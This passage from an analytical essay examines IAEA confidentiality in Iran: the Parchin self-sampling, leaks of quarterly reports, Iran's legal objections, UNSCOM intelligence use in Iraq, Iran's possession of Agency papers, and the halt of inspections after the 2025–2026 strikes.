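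Letting the inspected side handle the cloth had some precedent, since operators of reprocessing plants already did so in highly radioactive cells, under an inspector's direction. At Parchin the reason was military secrecy rather than radiation, so the arrangement was closer to managed access, and Iran had more opportunity to use the restriction to its advantage.

Amano gave the Board a fuller explanation on 21 September, the day after he visited the building with his head of safeguards. He confirmed that Iranians had taken the swipe samples. An Iranian spokesman said no inspectors were present when they did so. According to Amano, the Agency's safeguards for such cases included video and still cameras, satellite positioning to track the sampling, a review of the recordings, and the return of unused sampling kits. He said the Agency was satisfied that the samples were authentic.

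These measures deal with most of the obvious tricks. A continuous recording can show that the technician wiped the chosen spot and sealed the cloth in the Agency's container, and counting the unused kits makes it harder to substitute a spare. But an inspector in the room can notice fresh plaster just outside the camera's view and ask for another swipe there. Cameras are a reasonable substitute if the Agency can choose good sampling points beforehand, which is difficult in a building its inspectors have never entered.

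Amano's explanation came too late for the Senate vote on 10 September, when the deal's supporters blocked a resolution to reject it. Amano could probably have described the general procedure in August without identifying any sensitive part of Parchin. The leaked draft, if accurate, contained little of use to a spy or an air force. Iran could also have agreed to release the text, but chose not to.

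### What the samples showed

The Agency reported its results on 2 December 2015. The samples contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The Agency considered two particles too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material in the building. Iran had said it used the building to store chemicals for making explosives, but neither the samples nor the satellite images supported this. Amano and his colleague had found no equipment in the building, but saw signs of recent renovation.

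The Agency also concluded that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the Agency's ability to verify what had happened there. It assessed that before the end of 2003 Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon, and that Iran had continued some of the work until 2009. On 15 December, the Board voted to close the matter. The following June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US officials thought the uranium particles were probably connected with the old weapons programme.

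The results weaken the simplest version of the critics' charge, because if Iran had controlled the sampling completely, it would presumably not have handed over evidence that contradicted its own story. But the results do not prove that the sampling was good, because a more thorough search might have found more uranium.

If senators had received the signed arrangement in August, they would have known who was to take the swipe samples and whether the Associated Press had the right text. They would then have debated whether cameras could replace an inspector. That would have been a better debate to have before a vote because outside experts could have tested the procedure in any building with the same equipment, though no test could have recovered whatever Iran had removed from Parchin in the previous three years.

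## Confidential reports on Iran that reached the press

Iran and the Agency meant to keep the Parchin arrangement permanently secret. The Agency's regular reports on Iran start out confidential, but news agencies often quote them on the day the Secretariat sends them to member states. The Board commonly publishes them about a week later. Iran has complained about the early leaks since 2005, and in 2021 it argued on legal grounds against both the leaks and the official publication.

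### The path of a quarterly report

The Secretariat writes a report on Iran before each quarterly meeting of the Board, and the Board largely decides what the report covers. In November 2025 the Board asked for the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium and for Iran's centrifuge inventory, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The Secretariat marks the finished report "For official use only" and posts it on GovAtom, the restricted website for member governments. The Secretariat also reports to the UN Security Council.

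Reporters got the June 2026 report on Thursday 4 June, the day the Secretariat issued it. An Associated Press story published that day, ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026), quoted several passages. Reuters had also seen the report and a second confidential one, according to The Korea Times (2026). After the Board derestricted the report on 10 June, anyone could confirm that the Associated Press had quoted it accurately.

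The Board took eight days to release the IAEA's September 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), and five days to release the February 2026 report. Leaks of such reports bring publication forward by about a week. But during that week governments are deciding how to vote, and the public knows only the passages that reporters chose to quote.

### The leaks of 2020

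On 5 June 2020 the Secretariat distributed two reports on Iran. Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, wrote on Twitter that Western news agencies had published one of them "5 minutes after its distribution", according to Iran News' *Leaked IAEA confidential report on Iran outrageous*. Interfax's *Leak of IAEA's confidential report aims to undermine JCPOA* reports that he had made much the same complaint the previous November, and TASS's *Iranian report leak reveals lack of confidentiality in IAEA* reports another leak in March.

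One of the June reports said Iran had refused inspectors access to two places where it might have kept undeclared material. The other covered the 2015 nuclear deal. PassBlue's *The IAEA Voices ‘Serious Concern’ Over Blocked Access to Certain Iranian Sites* (2020) printed that report's figure for Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. The stock had grown from 1,020.9 kg to 1,571.6 kg in three months, and the deal allowed 202.8 kg.

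Iran answered the first report publicly, in a reply the Agency published on 9 June as *Communication dated 8 June 2020 received from the Permanent Mission* (IAEA, 2020). A week later, in *Statement by Russian Governor of the IAEA Board of Governors*, Ulyanov (2020) told the Board that reports on Iran became public as soon as they appeared on its confidential website. He said the leaks were seriously hampering the Board's work and asked the Secretariat to devise practical measures against them. Russia sided with Iran against the United States at the time, but his account of the timing fits the dates of the news stories.

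Iran told the Agency in a confidential letter that it would install three more cascades of an advanced centrifuge, the IR-2m, in its underground plant at Natanz. The Secretariat passed this on to member states in a report, and Reuters published the details on 4 December 2020. Iran's envoy, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that the report had reached the media before Board members could find it, according to Financial Tribune's *IAEA Slammed for Breach of Confidentiality*.

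The 2015 deal allowed only an older, less efficient centrifuge in that plant, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* explains. The Agency had to tell the Board about a planned breach, and could hardly have done so usefully without naming the machines and their location. Still, Iran's private letter had become a news story in two steps, and Iran had no say in either. Gharibabadi promised legal action and blamed both the amount of detail in the reports and the way the Agency distributed them.

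### Iran's legal case

Gharibabadi sent the Director General a 20-page letter on 4 February 2021, and the IAEA published it at Iran's request as INFCIRC/954. It builds on an Iranian letter of September 2005, INFCIRC/657, which had asked the Agency to consider the threat of armed attack on nuclear plants when it wrote its reports. The argument of the 2021 letter runs as follows:

1. Paragraph 5 of the safeguards agreement lets the Agency give the Board specific information only as far as its task requires. Reports that list nuclear material in gram quantities and describe how Iran builds and runs its plants go well beyond that.
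2. The public may receive only summaries, and only if Iran agrees. A Board decision alone is therefore not enough to release a report.
3. The Agency distributes the reports too widely. Paragraph 5 mentions the Board, but more than 1,000 people from all member states can open them on GovAtom.
4. Former officials must keep the Agency's secrets, but the Agency does not hold them to this duty. The letter names Olli Heinonen, once the head of safeguards.
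5. Disclosure harms Iran's industry and security, so the Agency may be legally responsible for the damage.

The letter ends with thirteen proposals, including the confidentiality commission that Korea wanted in 1996. The table lists the other main proposals and their likely effects.

| Iran's proposal | Likely benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave detailed inspection results out of reports and briefings | Leaks would reveal less | The Board would have less evidence |
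| Publish reports only with Iran's consent | Iran could protect sensitive passages | Iran could also block an unfavourable report |
| Send reports only to Board members and stop relying on GovAtom alone | Fewer people could leak them | Board members could still do so |
| Stamp reports "confidential" | Readers would know the rules | Someone determined to leak would ignore the stamp |
| Remind governments of their duties and investigate breaches | The rules would reach beyond the staff | The Agency cannot discipline a diplomat |
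| Investigate complaints about former staff | Retired officials would take more care | It is hard to prove where they got their information |

### How much the Board needs to know

Iran's complaint about detail is weakest where it concerns the Board. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, its resolution referred to Iran's failures "as detailed in" the Director General's report. A government voting on such a serious charge needs to know what inspectors found and how Iran explained it. Without that detail, it would have to accept the Secretariat's opinion or rely on its own intelligence services, an option many small countries don't have.

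A Board resolution asking for more detail cannot change an agreement between Iran and the Agency, as Iran could point out. But someone has to decide how much information the Agency's task requires, and it would make little sense to leave that decision to the state under investigation.

The rule on public summaries is stricter. The amounts of nuclear material that Iran has agreed to let the Agency publish are in "effective kilograms", a unit that the model safeguards agreement defines. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is:

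effective kilograms = kilograms of uranium × enrichment²

where the enrichment is a fraction, such as 0.6 for 60 per cent. The next table applies the formula to the uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, in the Agency's June 2026 report. It uses the upper limit of each enrichment range.

| Enrichment | Kilograms of uranium | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 1.0 |
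| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 15.1 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 7.4 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 158.7 |
| Total | 9,040.5 | 182.1 |

If the Agency published only the total of 182 effective kilograms, a reader could not tell whether Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium close to weapons grade or none, because about 73 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 per cent would produce the same total. Such a summary would protect Iran's secrets, but it would also hide whether Iran had uranium close to weapons grade, which is what worries other governments most.

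Iran has a better point about precision. No government's vote is likely to depend on whether the stock is 440.9 kg or about 440 kg. But rounding the figure would not protect Iran much, and the exact figures have some use. According to a footnote in the June report, the Agency had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, so only the remaining 8 kg was an estimate.

Locations are more dangerous to publish than precise figures because they would be far more useful to an air force. According to the same report, Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and the Board released that sentence on 10 June. IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi's Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information* describes a protest by Iran's mission in Vienna at public remarks by the Director General, Rafael Grossi, about where Iran keeps its material. Better security on GovAtom would not have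 prevented either disclosure.

### Does publication need Iran's consent?

Iran has a good case on the wording of paragraph 5. If the Agency needs a state's agreement to publish even a summary of its nuclear material, it is odd that the Board can publish a full report without that agreement. By October 2026 the Board had reported Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Board's power to do so justifies telling many governments, but not clearly the public.

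The practical case for publication is stronger than the legal one. Grossi has warned that Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, and anyone with the report can check this. The stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is between ten and eleven times the 25 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity.

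Outside analysts can also compare the reports with what governments say. In September 2025, Iran agreed with the Agency in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, but later announced that the deal was void. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cited the Agency's report of 12 November to point out that Iran had taken no steps to implement the deal and had not formally notified the Agency that it was over. Readers still cannot check whether inspectors weighed the uranium correctly, but they can notice when the Agency's figures are inconsistent or a politician's claims conflict with the reports.

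Requiring consent would let a suspected state block all of this. A narrower rule might let the state object to particular passages, such as those giving locations, and require the Board to give a reason if it published them anyway.

### Leaks by staff and leaks by governments

The Agency's secrecy rules bind its employees but not the diplomats who receive its reports. Iran argues that governments must also protect other members' secrets, but in its letter it asks the Director General only to remind governments of this duty and to investigate breaches.

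There is some evidence of leaks by staff, though not of the quarterly reports. In 1981 Senator Cranston said he had received internal documents from sources inside the Agency. In 2016 the Associated Press published part of a confidential document about Iran's long-term enrichment plans, and Iran wrote to the Agency to complain, according to Financial Tribune's *IAEA Denies Leaking Iran's Confidential Info*. The IAEA (2016) denied leaking information from Iran's declaration under the Additional Protocol. The denial covers only that information, and outsiders cannot check it.

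After an inspection of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant on 14 May 2025, inspectors mistakenly took some pages of design information to Vienna instead of leaving them in the IAEA's workplace at the plant. Nothing suggests that an outsider saw the pages. The IAEA returned them on 26 May and said it regretted the oversight. It said the pages partly described the plant's interior but contained nothing that compromised its security. Iran called this a breach of the safeguards agreement and withdrew its acceptance of the two inspectors involved. The IAEA thought the withdrawal unjustified because, in its view, nobody had breached confidentiality. Still, Iran had reason to be annoyed, since states sometimes keep design documents on site so that they do not leave it.

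The allegation about former officials is harder to assess. Iran had complained repeatedly about Heinonen, most recently in December 2020, and wanted the Agency to find out whether former officials could still open GovAtom. But the letter does not identify any secret he disclosed. A retired inspector who explains a leaked or published report on television may be using only general expertise, which the staff regulations do not forbid.

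Governments are a more likely source of the quarterly reports than the Secretariat, because news agencies tend to get the reports just after member states do. News agencies also obtain documents that governments write. On 7 June 2026 Reuters saw a draft resolution on Iran that the United States was circulating among Board members, according to a story Asharq Al-Awsat carried. The Secretariat did not write that draft, so it is an unlikely source. Grossi said in 2023 that early leaks of the quarterly reports frustrated him, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Frustrated at Iran Reports Being Leaked* (2023).

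This evidence is circumstantial, because an employee could also wait until distribution before sending a copy to a reporter. A leak before distribution would narrow down the possible sources more. Russia alleged such a leak at the UN in June 2020, when news agencies quoted a report by the Secretary-General on the Iran deal. Zakharova (2020), in *Briefing by Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Maria Zakharova*, said that member states had not yet received the report. If so, the source must have had an early copy, which rules out most governments. Gharibabadi's remark about December 2020 may also point to an early leak, but a reporter's contact may have opened the file before other diplomats noticed it.

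Iran's proposal to restrict the reports to the Board would help if leaks came from occasional lapses among many users. Suppose each of 1,000 users has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a given report. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

With three users for each of the 35 Board members, it would fall to about 10 per cent. But leaks that recur within minutes of distribution look more like the work of a few repeat leakers. Governments with strong views on Iran often have seats on the Board, so the new rule might not exclude the people responsible.

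The speed of the leaks could help investigators. If a report reaches the press five minutes after it appears on GovAtom, and the leaked copy came from the website, the source must be among those who opened it in that time. The Agency could check its access records, but it would then have to decide what to say to a member government whose diplomat appeared in them.

### More detail about a suspected state

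Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, has said the Agency does not treat other countries this way, according to Eurasia Review's *Iran Accuses IAEA Of Leaking Confidential Information*. He is right that Iran gets unusual treatment. Even the restricted pages of the Agency's yearly report for 2018 reported nuclear material only for groups of states, while the quarterly reports on Iran list its uranium by enrichment level, name its plants and quote its letters.

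The difference follows from paragraph 5. The Board needs very little information about a country whose nuclear material accounts balance and whose inspections go smoothly. When inspectors find unexplained uranium, the Board needs to know where they found it, how much they found and what the state said about it. Kamalvandi argued that the Agency should publish such reports only after "a major development or diversion". But the Board often has to read the details to decide whether either has occurred.

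The result is still uncomfortable. A state under suspicion is more likely to face sanctions or an attack, so it may have good reason to fear disclosure just when the Agency has most reason to disclose. Other countries might consider this a fair consequence of leaving questions unanswered, since a state could regain its privacy by answering them, but Iran would reply that some of its critics will never be satisfied.

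Leaks can also discourage cooperation. IRNA's *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information* (2021) reports that Kamalvandi said in October 2021 that Iran would review its dealings with the Agency unless the release of its letters stopped. He added that work under the safeguards agreement would continue. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, after the attacks on its plants. It cited security concerns and the Agency's failure to condemn the strikes, so leaks were at most a background grievance. The suspension did reduce the information that could leak. The June 2026 report gives the uranium stock as it was a year earlier because the Agency had no newer figures.

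### The complaint of November 2026

On Friday, 13 November 2026, the Secretariat circulated the next report that reached the press this way, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted it the same day. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025 but had never let inspectors see it, and the Agency did not know exactly where it was.

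The Associated Press also had the report. Its story, carried by Naharnet as *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, quoted a letter in which Iran raised a US offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The story also made public Iran's insistence that the Agency keep its work confidential and make sure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" the information. Iran's worry was reasonable, since the reward might tempt anyone with access to the Agency's files.

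Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, responded on 15 November, before the Board had met. He blamed US and European pressure for repeated early leaks to Western media and called the leaks a "structural and intentional flaw" in the Agency's management, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reported that he also accused the Agency of one-sided reporting and said cooperation would not improve under present conditions. Earlier that month, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

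France, Germany, Britain and the United States, by contrast, had praised the Agency's "professional, independent, and impartial work" in September, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

Baghaei was right to call the flaw structural. Russia had asked for practical measures in 2020, and more than six years later reporters were still getting the reports the day they were issued. Whoever passes them on presumably does so deliberately, but that does not show that the Agency's managers intend the leaks.

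The Agency could make the leaks less valuable by publishing a short version of each report when it sends the full one to the Board. This version could give the amounts of uranium and the Agency's conclusions but omit locations and quotations from the state's letters. Reporters would still want the full text, but they would no longer control the first account of it. Even the short version would need Iran's consent under Iran's reading of paragraph 5. Iran could consent in advance, as it has done for figures in effective kilograms.

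## Inspection data obtained by governments: Iraq and Iran

The inspected state can see what has leaked when a report reaches the press, but a government that secretly obtains inspection data will try to hide the fact. Evidence may emerge only years later, often through another country's spies. There is good evidence that the United States used UN inspections in Iraq for its own intelligence in the 1990s, and that Iran obtained confidential Agency papers between 2004 and 2006. There is much less evidence for Iran's accusation that the Agency has helped the states that bombed Iran, although one part of the accusation is hard to rebut.

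### American intelligence and the Special Commission

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The Agency handled the nuclear side. Unlike the Agency, the commission had few staff of its own, so governments lent it experts and went on paying their salaries.

The commission also relied on governments for information. Iraq was hiding weapons, so its declarations were a poor guide to where inspectors should look. The United States flew a U-2 spy plane for the commission, and several countries, including Israel, gave it tips and helped interpret what it found. The commission could not easily keep information from flowing back to these governments, because inspectors who wanted help with a photograph or a recording had to hand it over.

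In 1996 the commission began listening to the radio traffic of Iraqi units that it suspected of moving documents and equipment to hide them from its inspectors. Its chairman, Rolf Ekéus, had approved the operation. The inspectors needed American, British and Israeli help to interpret the recordings. But the same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so recordings useful for finding missile parts could also reveal where he was.

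In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the operation for its own purposes. Officials told *The New York Times* that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. That March, *The Washington Post* reported that the United States had helped set up a network that relayed pictures from the commission's cameras at Iraqi sites, and had hidden equipment in it to intercept Iraqi military communications, apparently without the commission's knowledge.

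The American government said publicly that it had helped the commission at the commission's request, and denied using it to undermine the Iraqi government. Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekéus in 1997, denied having allowed spying for any single country. But Ekéus said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had tried to use the inspections to gather information unrelated to banned weapons, including Saddam's movements. He had run the commission for six years and had little reason to discredit his own work. His statement and the officials' admissions are strong evidence that American intelligence used the commission for more than disarmament.

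It is less certain that the information was used to choose bombing targets. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included the security forces the commission had been studying. The military analyst William Arkin argued soon afterwards that the choice of targets reflected knowledge gained through the inspections. That is plausible, but the United States also had satellites and agents, and one cannot tell from a list of targets where each address came from.

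Iraq had been calling American inspectors spies for years. It expelled the Americans from the teams in November 1997 and stopped cooperating with the commission in October 1998. The inspectors left just before the bombing. The newspaper reports came too late to cause the break, but they made it very hard to send the commission back. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, told governments that intelligence should flow to the inspectors and not from them. UN inspections did not resume until November 2002.

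The Agency's inspectors left Iraq with the commission's in December 1998 and could not resume their work for the Security Council for almost four years. From January 2000, they returned once a year to check uranium still in storage, under Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement. Perhaps Iraq allowed these checks because they were narrower and gave it less to fear.

Iraq's accusation was partly true, but it was also a convenient excuse for a government that had spent years deceiving inspectors. The same may be true of Iran.

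### Agency papers in Iranian hands

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a building in Tehran and removed more than 100,000 documents about Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Four years later *The Wall Street Journal* saw some of the unpublished ones. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) reported, according to a summary of the article, that Iranian military and nuclear officials had obtained confidential Agency reports between 2004 and 2006. They wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to respond, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. The officials said they had obtained the reports through "intelligence methods".

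The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers* gives examples from the same article. Iran's intelligence service warned officials three days before an inspection of a heavy-water site near Arak. An Agency document that officials received on 19 May 2004 set out what the Agency knew about the site and 18 questions it planned to ask. The Agency also wanted to know why the closure date of a uranium mining company had changed, and in a handwritten note a senior official pressed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who led the weapons work, for an explanation that Iran could give.

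The newspaper got the papers from the intelligence service of a Middle Eastern country that opposes Iran's nuclear programme. Such a source can choose which pages to show and might forge some. A former Agency official told the newspaper that the Agency documents were authentic, but neither the Agency nor Iran would comment.

The IAEA gave its own view on 31 May 2025 in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), a report the Board had requested the previous November. The Agency said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) quotes the Agency as saying that this "raises serious concerns regarding Iran's spirit of cooperation" and could undermine safeguards in Iran. It adds that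 the Agency did not explain how Iran had obtained the documents.

On 9 June the Director General, Rafael Grossi, said the episode dated back several years and called such conduct "clearly incompatible with the spirit of cooperation", according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). His dating fits the papers the newspaper had seen, but the two accounts may not be independent. Albright and colleagues write that the Agency has the whole archive taken from Tehran, so its evidence may come from the same source.

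Even so, the Agency's finding adds a great deal, because the Agency wrote the originals and can compare them with the copies from Tehran line by line. A forger would have needed genuine Agency papers to pass that test. The handwritten Iranian notes are harder for the Agency to authenticate because it has no originals to compare them with.

Iran answered on 3 June 2025 in an explanatory note that the Agency circulated as INFCIRC/1297 (Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran, 2025). Iran objected to "slanderous language" in paragraph 60 of the report, apparently the passage about the documents. It said the Agency had presented no proof and demanded that it withdraw the accusation. The note does not mention the documents or offer another explanation of how copies could have reached an Iranian archive. Iran also attacked the Agency for relying on material from Israel, which it accused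 of sabotage and of assassinating Iranian scientists.

Iran's objection about proof is fair. The Agency could have identified one of the documents and shown how it matched the original, and it could probably have released a paper more than twenty years old with a few lines blacked out. But the lack of published proof isn't evidence that the finding is wrong. Iran very likely had the papers. There is also good evidence that officials used them to prepare cover stories, though it depends more on the Iranian notes. How Iran got the papers is unknown.

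A copy of the 18 questions would more likely have come from an employee, a computer or an inspector's luggage than from a diplomat. Diplomats from many countries can read a Board report, but inspectors have no reason to send them a list of questions for a coming visit. Each of the three likelier sources would call for a different remedy, so the Agency's silence about how the list got out matters to every other inspected state.

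### Why it helps to know what the inspector knows

Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told the newspaper the danger was that Iran could admit what the Agency already knew, volunteer what it would soon find out anyway, and concentrate on hiding the rest.

Suppose a government has ten incriminating facts about a site, and the Agency has already learned four of them. If the government denies any of those four, inspectors will know it is lying. But it doesn't know which four they have. If it admits m of the ten facts, chosen at random, the chance that these include all four is:

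C(6, m − 4) / C(10, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Facts admitted | Facts still hidden | Chance that inspectors find no contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 7% |
| 8 | 2 | 33% |
| 9 | 1 | 60% |

Even a government that admits nine of its ten facts, chosen at random, has a 40 per cent chance of being caught hiding the tenth. With a copy of the Agency's file, it can admit only the four facts the Agency already knows and hide the other six without being contradicted until inspectors learn something new. A real government would not choose at random, because it could guess much of what the Agency knows from the inspectors' earlier questions, but with the file it would not need to guess.

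An honest government gains very little from the same file, because it would have disclosed all ten facts anyway. The main benefit is time to look up old records.

The file can also expose the Agency's sources. If only five people knew that a company's closing date had been changed, and the Agency's paper mentions the change, a security service that reads the paper has only five suspects. Exposure could be fatal for an informant, and it would discourage other people and governments from passing on information.

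However, there is a case for showing a suspected state the evidence. A photograph would help an innocent official who may not remember what stood in a yard twenty years ago. Iran's Permanent Mission complained in its note that the Agency had made several claims without first raising them with Iran. It said nobody had asked about cylinders for uranium hexafluoride at Varamin, where the Agency thinks Iran ran a secret pilot plant until 2003. It also said Iran would have explained certain photographs of a warehouse district at Turquzabad if the Agency had shown them.

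It would help a guilty official even more. Inspectors can protect themselves by asking for a full account before they show the picture, then giving the state a chance to explain any conflict. This order is fair to an honest state, which will correct its mistakes when it sees the evidence. Inspectors have to keep the picture secret only until they have the first answer. By May 2025 the Agency had been asking about these places for about six years, and it could reasonably have shown Iran more of its evidence before publishing its conclusions.

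### A breach that nobody knew about

Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in their 2010 review that they knew of no case in which the Agency had violated its duty of confidentiality. Iranian officials had been annotating the Agency's papers at least four years before the review.

The review may still have been correct by its own criteria. If Iranian spies copied the papers from a computer, the Agency had not disclosed anything, although it might have failed to take "every precaution", as the model safeguards agreement requires. If an employee handed them over, that was a serious breach, and the reviewers had no way to discover it. The public learned of the papers in 2022 and the Agency confirmed the matter in 2025, some two decades after the event. The discovery was partly luck, because it depended on a burglary by a hostile intelligence service.

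The absence of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred. If detection takes fifteen years on average, an organisation with a spy today might not find out until the 2040s. The Agency's conclusions about other countries rest on the same confidential files, and there is no public account of whether anyone checked which other files were exposed.

### Iran's accusations against the Agency

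Iran has long suspected that inspections help its enemies. In September 2012 its atomic energy chief, Fereydoun Abbasi, told the Agency's General Conference that saboteurs had blown up power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant the previous month, and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit within a day. He suggested that saboteurs might have infiltrated the Agency. The timing was suspicious but proves little, because an unannounced visit will sometimes follow an accident or attack by chance, and saboteurs could have found the power lines without an inspector's help.

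In June 2025, Iranian state media made a graver charge. They published what they described as captured Israeli documents, and reported that these showed the Agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. No independent body is known to have authenticated the documents. Grossi did not address the charge in his September report to the Board. Some of the scientists' names were already public. A UN sanctions list had included Fakhrizadeh since 2007, thirteen years before his assassination. To support the charge, Iran would need to show that the Agency passed on a name that Israel did not already have.

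The only admitted lapse was at Fordow, where inspectors took design pages to Vienna by mistake. The Agency returned them on 26 May 2025, and American aircraft bombed the plant on 22 June. In its account of Iran's letter of complaint, dated 14 August, the IAEA mentions no claim that the pages had helped the bombers, although the timing might suggest a leak.

The United States hardly needed those pages to find Fordow. Albright and colleagues write that Western intelligence discovered the plant while Iran was still building it in secret. Iran put it under safeguards only after it was exposed in 2009. Western governments therefore knew the location before inspectors did. Details an attacker would want, such as the depth of a hall or the thickness of a door, could still have leaked later.

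Other attacks fit the theory of an Agency leak even less well. Iran told the Agency on 12 June 2025 about its new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Iran later said the plant had been "subjected to" military attacks. Reuters reported that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that the attackers hit, while the Agency still does not know its exact location. The attackers therefore could not have learned that location from the Agency's files.

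On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The IAEA used satellite images to identify damage at the Natanz enrichment plant, the heavy-water plant at Khondab, and a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. By then inspectors had been shut out of Natanz for more than eight months, so the strike there cannot have relied on recent inspections. It could have relied on inspectors' older knowledge of the buildings, but commercial satellites also photograph them.

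In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had in effect become an enemy who was "relaying information on to them". Prensa Latina, which reported the interview, mentioned no evidence and said the Agency had not immediately responded. Eslami did not identify a document or say what Grossi had passed on, so no one, including the Agency, can test the claim.

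Iran made a better argument in a statement to member states on 18 November, which the Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports. Iran said that the United States, as a Board member, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that nobody could guarantee it would not use the information for more attacks. A year earlier the Board had asked the Director General to report where Iran keeps its uranium, and American diplomats read those reports by right, so the argument doesn't depend on a spy or on misconduct by Grossi.

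At the Board the next day, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspecting the bombed plants. That doesn't answer Iran's point, because a government can use lawfully received information to choose a target, and the Agency cannot stop it.

The United States is also offering a $20 million reward, which can include relocation, for details of Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel, according to AFP's *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026). EconoTimes' *Iran Asks U.N. and IAEA to Condemn U.S. Nuclear Reward Offer* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked Grossi in a letter of 10 November to protect inspection data and put the matter before the Board. The offer does not show that anyone in the Agency has sold anything. If anything, it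 suggests that the United States lacks some of what Iran accuses the Agency of supplying. But Iran is entitled to ask what Grossi has done to protect the Agency's files.

### How the inspections stopped

Iran was among the most heavily inspected countries in the world before the war. In a June 2025 note, Iran's Permanent Mission cited 493 inspections there in 2024 and about €22.6 million of spending from the Agency's regular budget. It took these figures from the Agency's yearly Safeguards Implementation Report, whose figures for individual countries are normally restricted. Iran was free to publish its own figures and did so because they helped its case.

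The bombing stopped the inspections on 13 June 2025. The IAEA says it halted its fieldwork for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors. On the first day of the attacks, Araghchi wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any material it moved out of a safeguarded plant. A government under air attack has an obvious reason to move its uranium secretly, and from 13 June the IAEA could not check where Iran's uranium was.

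On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met, including the safety of Iran's nuclear plants and scientists. The Agency maintained that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

In August Iran proposed a new arrangement under which the Agency would request inspections of undamaged plants case by case. For the damaged plants, Iran would submit a report within a month of concluding the arrangement, and the two sides would negotiate about cooperation only after that. Grossi offered to adapt the inspections to Iran's security concerns but insisted on the existing agreement. He wanted special reports on the uranium at the bombed plants and ordinary advance notice for inspections elsewhere. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 27 and 28 August.

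Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September that set out procedures for inspections and notifications at all declared plants. Iran also agreed to report on the damaged plants but never did. Later that month, UN sanctions on Iran came back into force at the request of Britain, France and Germany, and Iran began calling the agreement void. On 20 November the Board adopted a resolution demanding more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran told Grossi the same day that the agreement was "no longer valid".

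Inspectors got some access in those months. By late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once except a power plant under construction at Karun, according to an Associated Press (AP) story in Newsday about the Agency's report. A later AP story, in November, described Bushehr as the only facility inspected since June 2025. The February account is probably right, because it quotes the Agency directly.

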